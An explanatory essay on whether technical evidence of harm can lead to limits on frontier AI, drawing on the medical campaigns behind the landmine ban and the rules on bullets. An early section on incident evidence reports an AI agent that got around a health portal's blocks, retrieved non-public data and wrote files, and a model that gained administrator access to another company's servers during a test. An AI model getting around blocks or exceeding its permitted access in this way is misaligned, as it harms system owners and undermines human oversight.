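# Can Technical Experts' Evidence of Harm Lead to Restrictions on Frontier AI, as Medical Evidence Did for Weapons?

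## What is harm evidence, and how could it lead to a restriction?

Physicians and surgeons supplied evidence in the campaigns against landmines, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons, and some of those campaigns ended in bans. AI researchers now hold similar material: records of damage done by AI systems, and test results that show what the systems can do. Can that material lead governments or companies to limit the most capable AI? Doctors have drawn the comparison with weapons themselves. In 2023 an international group that included members of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War called AI a threat akin to nuclear weapons in the 1980s (Axios, *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"*, 2023). In July 2026 Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican urged leaders to halt the arms races in nuclear weapons and AI (Diaz-Maurin, *AI for peace*, 2026). That October,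 in *Physicians for AI Safety* (2026), Armitage and two other physicians cited the doctors' anti-nuclear movement as precedent for a new campaign on AI. Governments have also begun to act on expert warnings. On 30 November, after a briefing from the state's own AI testers, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

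### Evidence and restrictions

Harm evidence means observations, measurements or models that show what damage a technology does or could do. A surgeon's record of amputations is harm evidence, and so is a calculation of how many people a nuclear explosion would burn.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can browse, write files and run programs over many steps without a person approving each one. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. This makes rules for frontier AI harder to write than rules for landmines, because a landmine made in 1990 still counts as a landmine today.

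Incident evidence consists of records of harm or near-harm that an AI system caused outside a planned test, or by escaping the limits of one. Armitage describes a case of each. In June 2026 an Australian government health portal repeatedly blocked an OpenAI agent assigned to research public medical spending. The agent got around the blocks, retrieved non-public information and wrote files to the server, though nobody had told it to break in. In July an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test gained administrator-level access to the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. This counts as an incident because the model went beyond the limits of the test.

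An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, before or after release. For example, it might test whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software, or whether it will go around a block it encounters. A model may be able to do something without tending to do it. Researchers can repeat evaluations under conditions they choose, which is a big advantage over incidents. But an evaluation doesn't show that anyone has been harmed yet, and a sceptic can always reply that the real world differs from the test.

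A restriction is a binding or voluntary limit on building, releasing, transferring or using a technology. Appeals and proposals do not count. Burnham wants states to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but this is still a proposal. Two of its four guardrails, which concern openness about risks and checks by independent experts, would not be restrictions even if adopted, because a developer could meet both and still release any system it liked.

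### Four levels of restriction

The lightest restriction is one a developer sets for itself. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and then released it in stages until November. No outside body had required this or could have stopped the company from changing its mind.

A national law binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction. Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and other states make it an offence to use weapons that hurt soldiers more than their military purpose requires, according to *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*. This is a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which treats the war-wounded and promotes the laws of war.

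The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its Protocol I bars the states that join it from using weapons whose main effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a review of past attempts to limit weapons, gives the example of a bullet that leaves shards of glass in the wound. The shards are harder for a surgeon to find and remove, and an army does not need them to disable a soldier.

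States may also follow a norm without a treaty. In 1977 the negotiators of Additional Protocol II, a treaty on civil wars, dropped the prohibition on needlessly injurious weapons from their draft in a last-minute deal to simplify the text. States have behaved as if it were there. The ICRC found no state that claimed a right to use such weapons in any type of conflict, and it regards the prohibition as customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states and binds them. Scharre and Lamberth also describe tacit restraint, a looser, non-binding arrangement in which rivals hold back without saying so.

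These levels are not ranked from weak to strong. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, and at first they kept to those limits. Then commanders found the limits hard to follow in a real war, and states stopped observing them. Scharre and Lamberth therefore count an agreement as successful only if it changes what states do.

### Four jobs evidence can do

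Evidence can put a problem on officials' agenda. One vivid case may be enough, and precision matters little. Scharre and Lamberth summarise the work of the legal scholar Sean Watts, who includes notoriety among the features that affect whether states will regulate a weapon. Public disapproval and civil-society campaigns both add to a weapon's notoriety. Rebecca Crootof, who studied weapons bans in particular, is more doubtful and calls the influence of advocacy and public opinion "far from decisive".

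Evidence can meet a legal test. If a rule already prohibits anything with a certain effect, campaigners who prove that effect have a legal complaint as well as a moral one. They only have to persuade a government that the effect occurs, not that it is bad.

Evidence can change what officials believe, typically about how large or likely a harm is. The British announcement is a current example. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the directors of the government body that tests frontier models briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The institute judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham then told a parliamentary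 committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office attributes that view to conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies.

Beliefs about harm have a limited effect on whether states restrict a weapon. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states weigh how horrible a weapon seems against how useful it is, and usefulness matters most. Harm evidence affects only how horrible the weapon seems. Evidence that a weapon works poorly might persuade a defence ministry more than evidence that it is cruel.

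Finally, evidence can show where a line can be drawn. Scharre and Lamberth consider clarity essential because each state has to know what it and its rivals may do, and they find that simple lines ("no gas") hold better than complicated ones. Invisibility to X-rays is a good line because any hospital with the equipment can check it. Technical experts are probably hardest to replace in this role, since it takes measurement to tell which versions of a technology are dangerous. For AI, the obvious candidate is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator has said that extra safeguards or limits apply.

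Evidence that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. For example, a shocking incident can hold a government's attention for a week without showing what should be restricted.

### The rule against superfluous injury

Medical evidence about weapons had to meet a legal test that predates all of the campaigns and originated in the response to a Russian bullet. According to the historical note *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, Russian military authorities invented a projectile in 1863 that exploded on contact with hard surfaces, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. A modified version from 1867 exploded on contact with soft surfaces, including the human body. In 1868 Russia convened an international military commission, which produced the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the first formal agreement to prohibit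 a particular weapon in war.

The parties argue in the preamble that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do this. They conclude that arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that object, and that using them is therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. But their promise was much narrower, as they gave up only the use of explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grammes in wars among themselves. They made no promise about manufacture, and their obligation lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the war.

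The weight limit is now out of date, but the argument behind it survived in later treaties. *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* (Meyrowitz, 1994) traces it through a draft declaration at Brussels in 1874 to Article 23(e) of the Hague Regulations of 1899. States adopted largely the same text in 1907. The Hague Regulations made the principle binding law, but only as one item in a list of specific prohibitions. In 1977, Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions made it a separate "basic rule" that armies may not use weapons or methods of fighting of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Article 36 of the same protocol obliges states to check whether new weapons would be lawful before adopting them.

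Some of the changes in wording matter for anyone who brings evidence. The French original uses the phrase *maux superflus*, and Meyrowitz complains that English versions translated this as "suffering", which leaves out the needless deaths and material damage that the French also covers. The 1907 English text prohibited arms "calculated to" cause unnecessary suffering, as if the issue were what the designer intended. The 1977 text has "of a nature to", which suits medical evidence better, because a surgeon can testify to what a weapon does but has no special knowledge of its designer's intentions.

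The rule protects combatants by limiting what an army may do to people it may lawfully attack. Other rules already prohibit causing injury and suffering to civilians, according to the ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury*. To find a breach, someone has to compare the injury with the military advantage. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as harm greater than what is unavoidable in achieving a lawful military goal. Medical facts are clearly relevant to this comparison. The ICRC considers whether a weapon inevitably causes serious permanent disability, and several military manuals prohibit weapons that make death inevitable. But wound data cannot show how much military advantage a weapon brings, and soldiers will usually claim to know that better than doctors.

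States also disagree about whether the rule alone can make a weapon illegal. France and Russia told the court that states must also prohibit the weapon by treaty. Most other states that made submissions did not set this condition, and the court assessed nuclear weapons under the rule itself. The ICRC lists weapons that states have cited as causing unnecessary suffering, from barbed lances to incendiary weapons, but concludes that there is too little consensus to say that all of them violate the rule. So even with a century-old legal test, a physician with good data would often still need governments to agree on a specific ban.

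AI researchers have less to work with, because no equivalent treaty or customary rule prohibits AI systems that by their nature cause more harm than their purpose requires. AI weapons are the exception. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that the existing laws of war apply to any technology, so they cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and rule some of them out altogether. (Many such weapons, including mines, need no AI.) The ICRC still wants new binding rules for these weapons. Outside war, national laws on negligence, product safety or data protection may cover particular harms from a chatbot or a coding agent, but a researcher who has documented the harm cannot point to a standing prohibition like the one in the St Petersburg Declaration.

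A similar rule for AI would also be hard to write. The 1868 argument works because it names a single legitimate purpose and condemns whatever goes beyond it, but a general-purpose model has many purposes. The ability to find a flaw in a hospital's software is equally useful for repairing it and for breaking into it, so "superfluous" has no obvious meaning until someone says which use the model is for. For now, evidence about AI has to work mainly by shaping the agenda, changing officials' beliefs and helping to decide where lines are drawn.

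### When did evidence drive a restriction?

A restriction that follows evidence need not be a result of it. Three questions help to tell:

1. Did the evidence come before the decision?
2. Did the decision-makers cite it?
3. Would the restriction probably have come without it?

Evidence drove a restriction if the first two answers are yes and the third is no. If the third answer is unclear, we can fairly say only that the evidence contributed.

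Dates usually settle the first question because they show whether a study appeared only after governments had decided. Citation is a weaker sign of influence than it seems. Officials may cite humanitarian evidence to hide their real reasons for a decision, or not mention a secret briefing that persuaded them. The preamble to the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration is written in terms of humanity throughout, but national interest divided the delegations because some governments expected to gain from new munitions and others saw them as a threat.

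The third question is the hardest, since nobody can rerun history without the evidence, but one can look for other causes that would have been sufficient. The first thing to check is whether the restriction's supporters gave up much by accepting it. Scharre and Lamberth observe that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective, and a ban on a weapon that no army wanted is weak evidence that medical data can lead to restrictions. They also point to fear of retaliation, which keeps armies to an agreement in wartime, and to money, since the states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 wanted above all to avoid an expensive race to build warships. For frontier AI, commercial value should be considered alongside military value. Another useful check is to look for a comparable technology for which the evidence was just as good and no restriction followed.

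Britain's announcement already shows how hard it is to separate the effect of expert evidence from other causes. The AI Security Institute's letter came before Burnham's statement, and the Prime Minister's Office cites it. But a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, and Burnham told the same committee that AI tools appeared to have assisted it. If states agree a Manchester Compact, someone will have to work out whether the letter or the attack did more to bring it about, and whether Britain would have sought one anyway.

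## What did surgeons' data contribute to the landmine ban?

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans antipersonnel mines, is the obvious candidate for a restriction that resulted from medical evidence. An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it, pulls a tripwire or picks it up. Armies had laid these mines in huge numbers since the Second World War, but doctors had published little about the wounds until 1991, when two members of the ICRC's medical staff wrote about them.

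### What the surgeons measured

Coupland and Korver (1991), in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, reviewed the records of 757 patients with mine injuries admitted to two ICRC hospitals in one calendar year. They could not say where the hospitals were because of the ICRC's neutrality. For each patient, they noted where the wounds were, how often the patient went to the operating theatre, how much blood was given, and what disability remained. Then they sorted the patients by how the mine had gone off.

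| | Stood on a buried mine (pattern 1) | Hit by fragments from a mine nearby (pattern 2) | Was handling the mine (pattern 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 201 | 369 | 41 |
| Mean operations per patient | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Patients who received blood | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| Legs or feet lost | 210 | 22 | 1 |
| Arms or hands lost | 12 | 14 | 39 |

The records of the other 146 patients were too vague or ambiguous to classify.

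Survivors who had stood on a mine had the worst injuries. In most cases the mine had torn off the foot or part of the leg, and surgeons later had to amputate 15% of the injured legs that remained. Most of the 41 patients injured while handling a mine lost a hand or part of an arm, and ten also had eye injuries.

Coupland and Korver write that a patient who has stood on a mine usually becomes a double amputee. This looks wrong, because their 201 patients lost only 210 legs or feet in total. Coupland and Russbach (1994), in *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines*, later gave figures for 3,264 mine patients, of whom 1,284 had one leg amputated and 110 had both. The usual result was one lost leg and damage to the other.

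Coupland's *Assistance for Victims of Anti-personnel Mines*, an ICRC booklet from about 1997, compared mine injuries with wounds from other weapons, which the 1991 paper had not done. Patients with buried-mine injuries spent 32 days in hospital on average, against 18 for bullet wounds and 14 for fragment wounds. They needed 320 units of blood per hundred patients, against 50 for bullet wounds.

Hospital records also leave out people who died before they arrived. Only six of the 757 patients died in hospital, but most had taken more than six hours to get there, and Coupland and Korver assumed that the worst wounded had died on the way. The records didn't reliably show who was a civilian, either. The paper counts only women, boys under 16 and men over 50 as non-combatants, so a 30-year-old farmer would have counted as a potential fighter. By that definition, non-combatants made up roughly 30%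 of patients in one hospital and under 15% in the other.

### Why a buried mine leaves a recognisable wound

A buried blast mine goes off only under pressure, normally from a foot, so the charge is right against that part of the body, whereas a bullet can hit any part from almost any distance. The upward blast shatters the foot and drives earth, grass and pieces of the foot into the other leg, the genitals and the arms.

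Some of the damage is hard to see. Diagrams in Coupland's booklet show the blast travelling up inside the leg, where it destroys deep muscle but spares the skin and the large calf muscle. The skin then falls back into place and covers the injury. This helps to explain why, in the 1991 figures, only seven of the 210 amputations in patients who had stood on a mine were at the foot. Another 149 were below the knee and 54 were above it.

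The wound is therefore a design-dependent effect, meaning that it results from how the weapon is built, regardless of who uses it or how. Coupland and Korver say that many of these mines are designed to incapacitate people by taking off all or part of the foot. A disciplined army that maps and fences its minefields may injure fewer civilians, but a soldier who steps on one of its mines suffers the same wound.

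### From hospital records to a public case

Three months before this paper appeared, Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch, now part of Human Rights Watch, had published *The Coward's War* (1991), a report on mines in Cambodia. The Los Angeles Times (1992) gave the report's main figures as 30,000 amputees inside Cambodia and another 5,000 to 6,000 in refugee camps on the Thai border. The report also found that the existing law, the mines protocol of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had failed to protect civilians. According to Physicians for Human Rights' *Where We Work*, the report was the first to call for a comprehensive ban. In 1992 Physicians for Human Rights and five other organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

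The demand for a ban came before the surgeons' classification of wounds and rested on simpler evidence of harm, a count of amputees.

The surgeons had more influence on their own employer. In April 1993 the ICRC's medical division brought 60 officers, diplomats, doctors, lawyers and mine-clearance experts to Montreux. It also invited mine manufacturers, who did not reply. Coupland and Russbach report that several participants wanted to prohibit all mines, while others preferred to start with those that were undetectable or had no self-destruct mechanism. In February 1994 the ICRC called for a total ban. In its own account, *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), the ICRC traces that decision to expert meetings it had called out of alarm at the number of mine casualties in its hospitals and anger at the nature of their injuries. According to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*,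 in 1995 it launched a public campaign, something it had never attempted before, with a potential audience of over 700 million people.

Hospital data could not show what mines did to people who never reached a hospital, or to victims' families. *Social cost of land mines in four countries* (Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes, 1995) reports a survey of 32,904 households in villages in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique, carried out between May 1994 and March 1995. The survey found 2,100 mine victims, about a third of whom had died in the blast, whereas the ICRC's two hospitals had lost fewer than one patient in a hundred. In Cambodia, 61% of victims had gone into debt to pay for treatment. Without mines, the surveyed households could have farmed more than twice as much land in Cambodia, but only 3.6% more in Mozambique.

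These are survey answers from places the teams could reach, and the researchers allow that communities may have exaggerated somewhat. The funders included the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which was helping to run the campaign for a ban. But the survey filled a gap, and it presented mines as a problem of food and debt as well as surgery.

### Were the mines any use?

This evidence did not rebut the military case for mines. In January 1994, a month before it called for a ban, the ICRC asked a group of national military experts about antipersonnel mines. They agreed that the mines were necessary and that no other system did the job as well for the same resources. They blamed the humanitarian problem on irregular forces. When states met in 1995 to review the 1980 convention, most were unwilling to give up mines or limit them strictly, usually because their defence ministries objected.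 According to the ICRC, they rarely offered facts to show that the mines worked.

The ICRC commissioned a study of whether antipersonnel mines were militarily useful. Its main author was Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance. In *Anti-personnel Landmines* (Blagden, 2004), he later described how he went from teaching the usefulness of mines to advising people not to use them. The 1996 study examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines played a major role in the outcome. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American planners expected to need 18 hours to get through the Iraqi minefields, but one division did it in two hours. In Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels crossed a border minefield 25 metres wide in about two hours, and people still got across after the Rhodesians widened it to two kilometres.

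Mines also killed the soldiers they were meant to protect. Tollefsen and Evans (2025) report in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that mines from a barrier laid by Australian forces killed 55 Australians and wounded about 250 in one Vietnamese province. The enemy had dug up many of these mines and reset them as booby traps.

This study mattered as much as the evidence of injuries because it dealt with the military advantage those injuries were weighed against, which surgeons had no authority to judge. Once experienced officers said the advantage was small, a defence ministry could no longer treat it as obvious. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the study's conclusions in a personal capacity.

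The study has weaknesses. The ICRC had already made up its mind when it commissioned the study, and the officers who met to agree the conclusions in 1996 took the opposite view from those the ICRC had consulted in 1994. The endorsers include an army medical chief and two judge advocates, who aren't the best witnesses on tactics. The study's test, whether mines decided a war, is also a high bar, because a weapon can save a platoon without deciding a war. By the study's own account, mines had some tactical value under demanding conditions, and the US Army maintained that they saved American lives. Still, a study the Pentagon commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses in 1994 also found antipersonnel mines much less useful than anti-tank mines, and the ICRC could hardly have influenced it.

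### The disputed global counts

Campaigners wanted a global figure for the number of mines, but the available estimates were poor. The Montreux meeting used an estimate of 100 to 200 million active mines. The US State Department estimated about 84 million, Andersson and colleagues cited 110 million, and *Landmine-Related Injuries, 1993-1996*, from the CDC, the American public health agency, gave about 120 million.

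Other famous numbers probably came from the same guesses. The United Nations projected that clearing the world's mines would take 1,100 years and cost $33 billion. For 110 million mines, that works out at exactly 100,000 mines a year and $300 a mine. If the count was wrong, both projections were wrong too.

The sharpest criticism came from Giannou, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own effort to ban mines. In *Antipersonnel landmines* (1997), he listed the claim of over 100 million mines among several "fictions". Nobody knew the number, he wrote, and it hardly mattered, because a square kilometre of farmland is lost whether it holds ten mines or ten million. In an example from the ICRC's 1996 study, some 10,000 people had abandoned the area around Mapulenge, a village in Mozambique, because of its reputation for mines. After three months' work, the clearance team had found four mines.

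The casualty figure was more reliable, but still uncertain. The usual claim was 2,000 deaths and injuries a month, or 24,000 a year. Giannou explains that the ICRC based its annual figure on hospital and limb-workshop statistics, internal reports and extrapolation from published surveys. He thought it conservative. The ICRC's registry of actual incidents recorded 9,384 casualties from January 1995 to November 1996, about 400 a month. Coupland was sure that the registry had missed most victims, which is plausible in countries without working hospitals, but about four-fifths of the usual figure was still inferred.

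Giannou also rejected the claim that most victims were civilians. He wrote that most are usually soldiers while a war lasts, and that civilian casualties come afterwards. His article appeared on 29 November 1997, after negotiators had settled the treaty text and days before the signing. The treaty's preamble says that mines kill or maim hundreds of people every week, "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians".

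### What produced the Ottawa Convention?

The surgeons' evidence came before the decision to ban landmines, and the treaty's preamble cites casualties, so the first two parts of the causal test are easy to meet. It's much harder to say whether states would have banned mines without that evidence.

In May 1996, the parties to the 1980 convention finished revising its mines protocol. They had the hospital data, the household survey and years of campaigning in front of them, and they agreed to tighter rules on matters such as marking and monitoring minefields, but not to a ban. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a ban that had been negotiated under a different procedure, although the medical evidence had barely changed.

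Under the 1980 convention, states decide by consensus, so a single government can block stricter rules. Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* (2026), calls the move to Ottawa an acknowledgement that the consensus rule limited what states could achieve. More than 40 states already supported a ban, and Canada invited them to meet separately. At that 1996 meeting, the Canadian minister Lloyd Axworthy challenged them to return within a year with a finished treaty, according to FSD's *Are landmines illegal?* (2026). Governments that wanted to keep their mines could stay away, but they could no longer block the others. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the treaty.

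The end of the Cold War probably made the ban cheaper for those who joined. Preparing for a land war in central Europe had been one of the main reasons for Western armies to keep mines, and in 1997 that war seemed remote. Finland and Poland, both neighbours of Russia, did not become full members until more than a decade later. Usefulness also fits what the treaty left out. Anti-vehicle mines can outlast a war too, and can blow up a bus as easily as a tank, but armies valued them and the convention does not cover them. (The medical case against them was also thinner, since the ICRC's surgeons had concentrated on antipersonnel mines.)

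Evidence of harm contributed to the ban, because campaign groups and sponsor states would have had little to support their case without it. The detailed wound data probably contributed less than the amputee counts and the stories of farmers and children, though some trauma researchers rate it higher. *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, a 2017 study, calls Coupland and Korver's paper an important basis of the campaign.

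Coupland was less satisfied, and pointed out in *Antipersonnel mines* (1997) that campaigners had concentrated on the fact that mines injure civilians and soldiers alike. He thought this very important, but said that it had "stolen attention" from soldiers, whom the rule against superfluous injury exists to protect. His strongest data showed that a buried mine does far more damage than is needed to put a soldier out of action. The campaign made little use of this argument, which would have applied even if no civilian had ever stepped on a mine. Meanwhile, ICRC doctors were trying to turn wound data into criteria for judging any weapon.

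### What the treaty changed, and the withdrawals

The convention bans its members from using, stockpiling, producing or transferring antipersonnel mines and requires them to destroy their stocks. It came into force in March 1999, and more than 80% of the world's states joined. Tollefsen and Evans, who both work for the ICRC, note that few production lines remain. The treaty has had less effect on armed groups. The Montreux experts had already identified these groups as heavy users of mines who did not feel bound by international rules. The ICRC warns that fighters are now laying homemade mines faster than anyone can clear them.

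In 2025 five members became the first to give notice that they would leave the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the United Nations in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Withdrawal takes six months, so all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, and has instead declared its obligations suspended. At the end of 2026 the convention still binds more than 150 states, but it has lost most of its members on Russia's European border.

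New injury evidence does not seem to have played any part in the five governments' decisions to leave the landmine ban. They cited national security and military necessity. The available medical and casualty data supported keeping the ban. Tollefsen and Evans report that recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants rose by 22% between 2022 and 2023, and that 84% of the victims whose status was known were civilians. The closest thing to a new claim about harm came from some states and analysts, who say that "smart" mines, which are supposed to destroy or disable themselves after a set time, would spare civilians. Tollefsen and Evans reply that the mechanisms are unreliable and that negotiators considered such mines in 1997 and chose to ban them too.

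The debate is again about whether mines are useful. Tollefsen and Evans cite Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first 1,000 days of the full-scale war in Ukraine, which contain no significant evidence that antipersonnel mines brought a measurable advantage. But Tollefsen and Evans say that reports on the war rarely distinguish these mines from anti-vehicle ones, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think antipersonnel mines don't help. A government that fears invasion may decide to keep every weapon that might slow an attacker, and better data on amputations would not address that fear.

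## Why did injury data fail as a general test for weapons?

The rule against superfluous injury covers every weapon. If surgeons could measure when an injury becomes excessive, campaigners would not need a separate treaty for each new weapon. Doctors started trying to measure this soon after the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, mostly for rifle bullets, and the ICRC tried again in the 1990s with far better data.

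### Bullet wounds from 1868 to 1918

In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, each side accused the other of firing the explosive bullets that the declaration had just prohibited. *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence* (Garibian, 2022) describes how doctors tried to settle the matter. French surgeons dissected an amputated thigh, found many tiny pieces of lead and concluded that the bullet had been explosive. A German colonel, Beckedorff, cited the pain of his own wound as evidence. The French doctor Nicaise replied that an explosive bullet would have hurt much more, but admitted that doctors knew little about the pain such bullets caused. Another doctor, Thierry, argued that an ordinary bullet could crush a thigh bone after a ricochet. Most doctors came to doubt the accusations and grew warier of what patients told them.

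Military surgeons were soon using the same skills to make bullets more destructive. In 1895 British officers in India worried that their new .303 rifle left wounds too small to stop a charge. An army surgeon who examined a prisoner shot by a firing squad found clean holes through the bones and no fractures. Medical officers on an expedition to Chitral, in what is now northern Pakistan, reported that wounded men could walk a long way for treatment. But the Chitralis had carried off their dead, so the surgeons saw only survivors. The arsenal at Dum Dum in Bengal then made a bullet with its tip filed off to expose the lead core, which spread on impact. The arsenal's superintendent tested the bullet on two bullocks and had a surgeon examine the carcasses.

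British officers justified the "dumdum" bullet by claiming that the people they fought in the colonies were indifferent to pain. The officers based this claim on racial theory and anecdotes about men who kept running after being hit, not on measurements.

The German surgeon Paul von Bruns ran his own firing trials, called the use of dumdums "brutally inhumane" in 1898, and took his findings to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Major Stevenson, a British military surgeon, replied that von Bruns had exaggerated the damage, but accepted that the bullet tore flesh more badly, since "for this it was invented". Another British doctor, Alex Ogston, pointed out that von Bruns had tested a different bullet, with a centimetre of the hard jacket stripped from its tip, while the dumdum had lost only two or three millimetres.

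W. Hays Parks, a US government lawyer who spent decades reviewing weapons, makes a similar complaint in *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition* (2010). He says the Germans used hunting ammunition in a rifle of the wrong calibre. He is less reliable on the politics. He describes the resulting ban as largely a protest against Britain's war with the Boers, "then in progress", but that war began in October 1899, after the conference had ended.

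Arthur Keith and Hugh Rigby tested bullets on a corpse. They chose one with about as much fluid in its tissues as a living body, because fluid affects how a bullet tears flesh. But they declined to judge whether the dumdum was unnecessarily cruel, writing that this was "rather a question for military experts than for medical men".

The states at The Hague banned bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Britain had asked for an exception for colonial wars but dropped the request when other countries refused to apply different rules to different enemies. Armies probably gave up little by accepting the ban. According to Parks, they continued to use fully jacketed bullets mainly because those bullets fed reliably through machine guns. Only 31 states have ever joined the declaration.

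The 1899 ban on expanding bullets also protected soldiers less than its supporters had hoped, because it covered how a bullet was made rather than the wound it caused. By 1910 the main armies had switched to pointed bullets, which flew further and straighter. Germany's new round had a range of 3,800 yards, against 2,700 for the old one. At close range, pointed bullets also tended to turn sideways in the body and break up. In British tests on animal carcasses in 1911, 63% of the army's standard bullets tumbled after impact. Parks says governments judged the extra range and accuracy to be worth the extra injury.

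This made wounds poor evidence of a crime. In August 1914 two French doctors examined a soldier with a very small entry wound in his forearm and an exit wound twice the size of a palm. They declared that an ordinary bullet could not have done this. But the German surgeon Stargardt, who X-rayed wounds from the regular British bullet, thought they looked exactly like dumdum wounds. Other German surgeons argued over his findings. Stevenson, by then defending Britain against German accusations, insisted that only the bullet or recognisable pieces of it could prove a breach.

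### The SIrUS Project

Robin Coupland, the ICRC surgeon who had classified landmine wounds, thought the law should have prohibited a type of wound rather than a type of bullet. A ban on soft-tipped bullets is easy to evade, because a designer can make an equally large hole by giving a legal bullet a higher velocity. In 1996 the ICRC held a symposium at Montreux that led to the SIrUS Project, named after "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". A group of experts in medicine, weapons, law and communications set out to measure the effects of ordinary weapons and use the results as a standard for judging all others.

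The injury data came from the ICRC's database of 26,636 people admitted to hospital with war wounds and from military medical publications covering about fifty years. The publications added figures on people who died before reaching hospital.

Next they looked at how bad the wounds were. The Red Cross wound classification, which ICRC surgeons had developed a few years earlier, sorts wounds into three grades by their features, regardless of the suspected weapon, with the largest wounds in Grade 3. Coupland's *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause “Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering”* (1998) gives the results for 8,295 patients. Grade 3 wounds made up 8.3% of wounds from shell, bomb and grenade fragments and 9.9% of bullet wounds. Among patients who reached hospital within a day, 4.0% of those hit by fragments and 4.6% of those hit by bullets died there. For burns the figure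 was 18.6%, though from only 102 patients.

The group derived a baseline from all this. At most 22% of people hit by ordinary weapons died before reaching hospital, and at most 5% of those who reached hospital died afterwards. Under 10% of the survivors who reached hospital had grade 3 wounds.

Coupland left buried antipersonnel mines out of the baseline because their effects were plainly different, and 6.2% of mine patients with amputations died in hospital. But armies had been using these mines for decades, and excluding a weapon because its effects differ makes the remaining weapons look more uniform.

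The group then proposed four criteria. A weapon would cause superfluous injury if, because of its design, it foreseeably had any of these effects on people:

| Effect | Weapons to which Coupland applied it |
| --- | --- |
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | Chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, buried mines |
| Death of more than 25% of casualties in the field, or more than 5% in hospital | Exploding bullets, buried mines, burning weapons |
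| Grade 3 wounds | Exploding bullets, dumdum bullets, buried mines |
| Injuries with no well-recognised and proven treatment | Blinding lasers, possibly chemical and biological weapons |

Every weapon that states had already prohibited met at least one criterion. Coupland offered this as support for the criteria, but it is weak evidence because the group knew which weapons were illegal when it wrote them. The harder test was whether the criteria would leave out weapons that armies regarded as legitimate, and ordinary bullets came close to the limits. If 12 more of the 2,706 bullet patients had died in hospital, bullets would have exceeded the 5% limit. The statistical range for the share of bullet wounds in grade 3 was 9.1% to 10.7%, which included the 10% baseline.

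Coupland intended the criteria for states' legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36. Reviewers would consider a weapon's injuries before its technology, which he hoped would spare them "legal wrangling". In October 1998, the World Medical Association asked its members to endorse the criteria, and thirteen national associations had done so by April 1999.

### A sniper and a tank crew

Suppose soldiers using a standard army rifle hit 100 enemies in ordinary fighting. They fire from long range, often at men behind cover, and many of the bullets strike arms and legs. On the SIrUS baseline, no more than 22 of the 100 die before reaching hospital, so the rifle passes.

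If a sniper used the same rifle and ammunition but aimed at the head and chest, 50 of the next 100 men hit might die where they fall. (The 50 is invented, but any number above 25 would exceed the limit.) Field mortality would then be twice the limit, so the rifle would fail on the raw numbers, although neither the rifle nor the bullet had changed. A less accurate shooter would bring it back under the limit. This result is perverse because an accurate shot is less likely to hit a bystander, and the rules that protect civilians favour accuracy.

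Coupland anticipated this problem. He used the example of a sniper himself, and wrote that the criteria covered only effects that depend on a weapon's design. A rifle bullet can deposit up to 2,500 joules of energy in the body because of its design, but the shooter determines where it hits.

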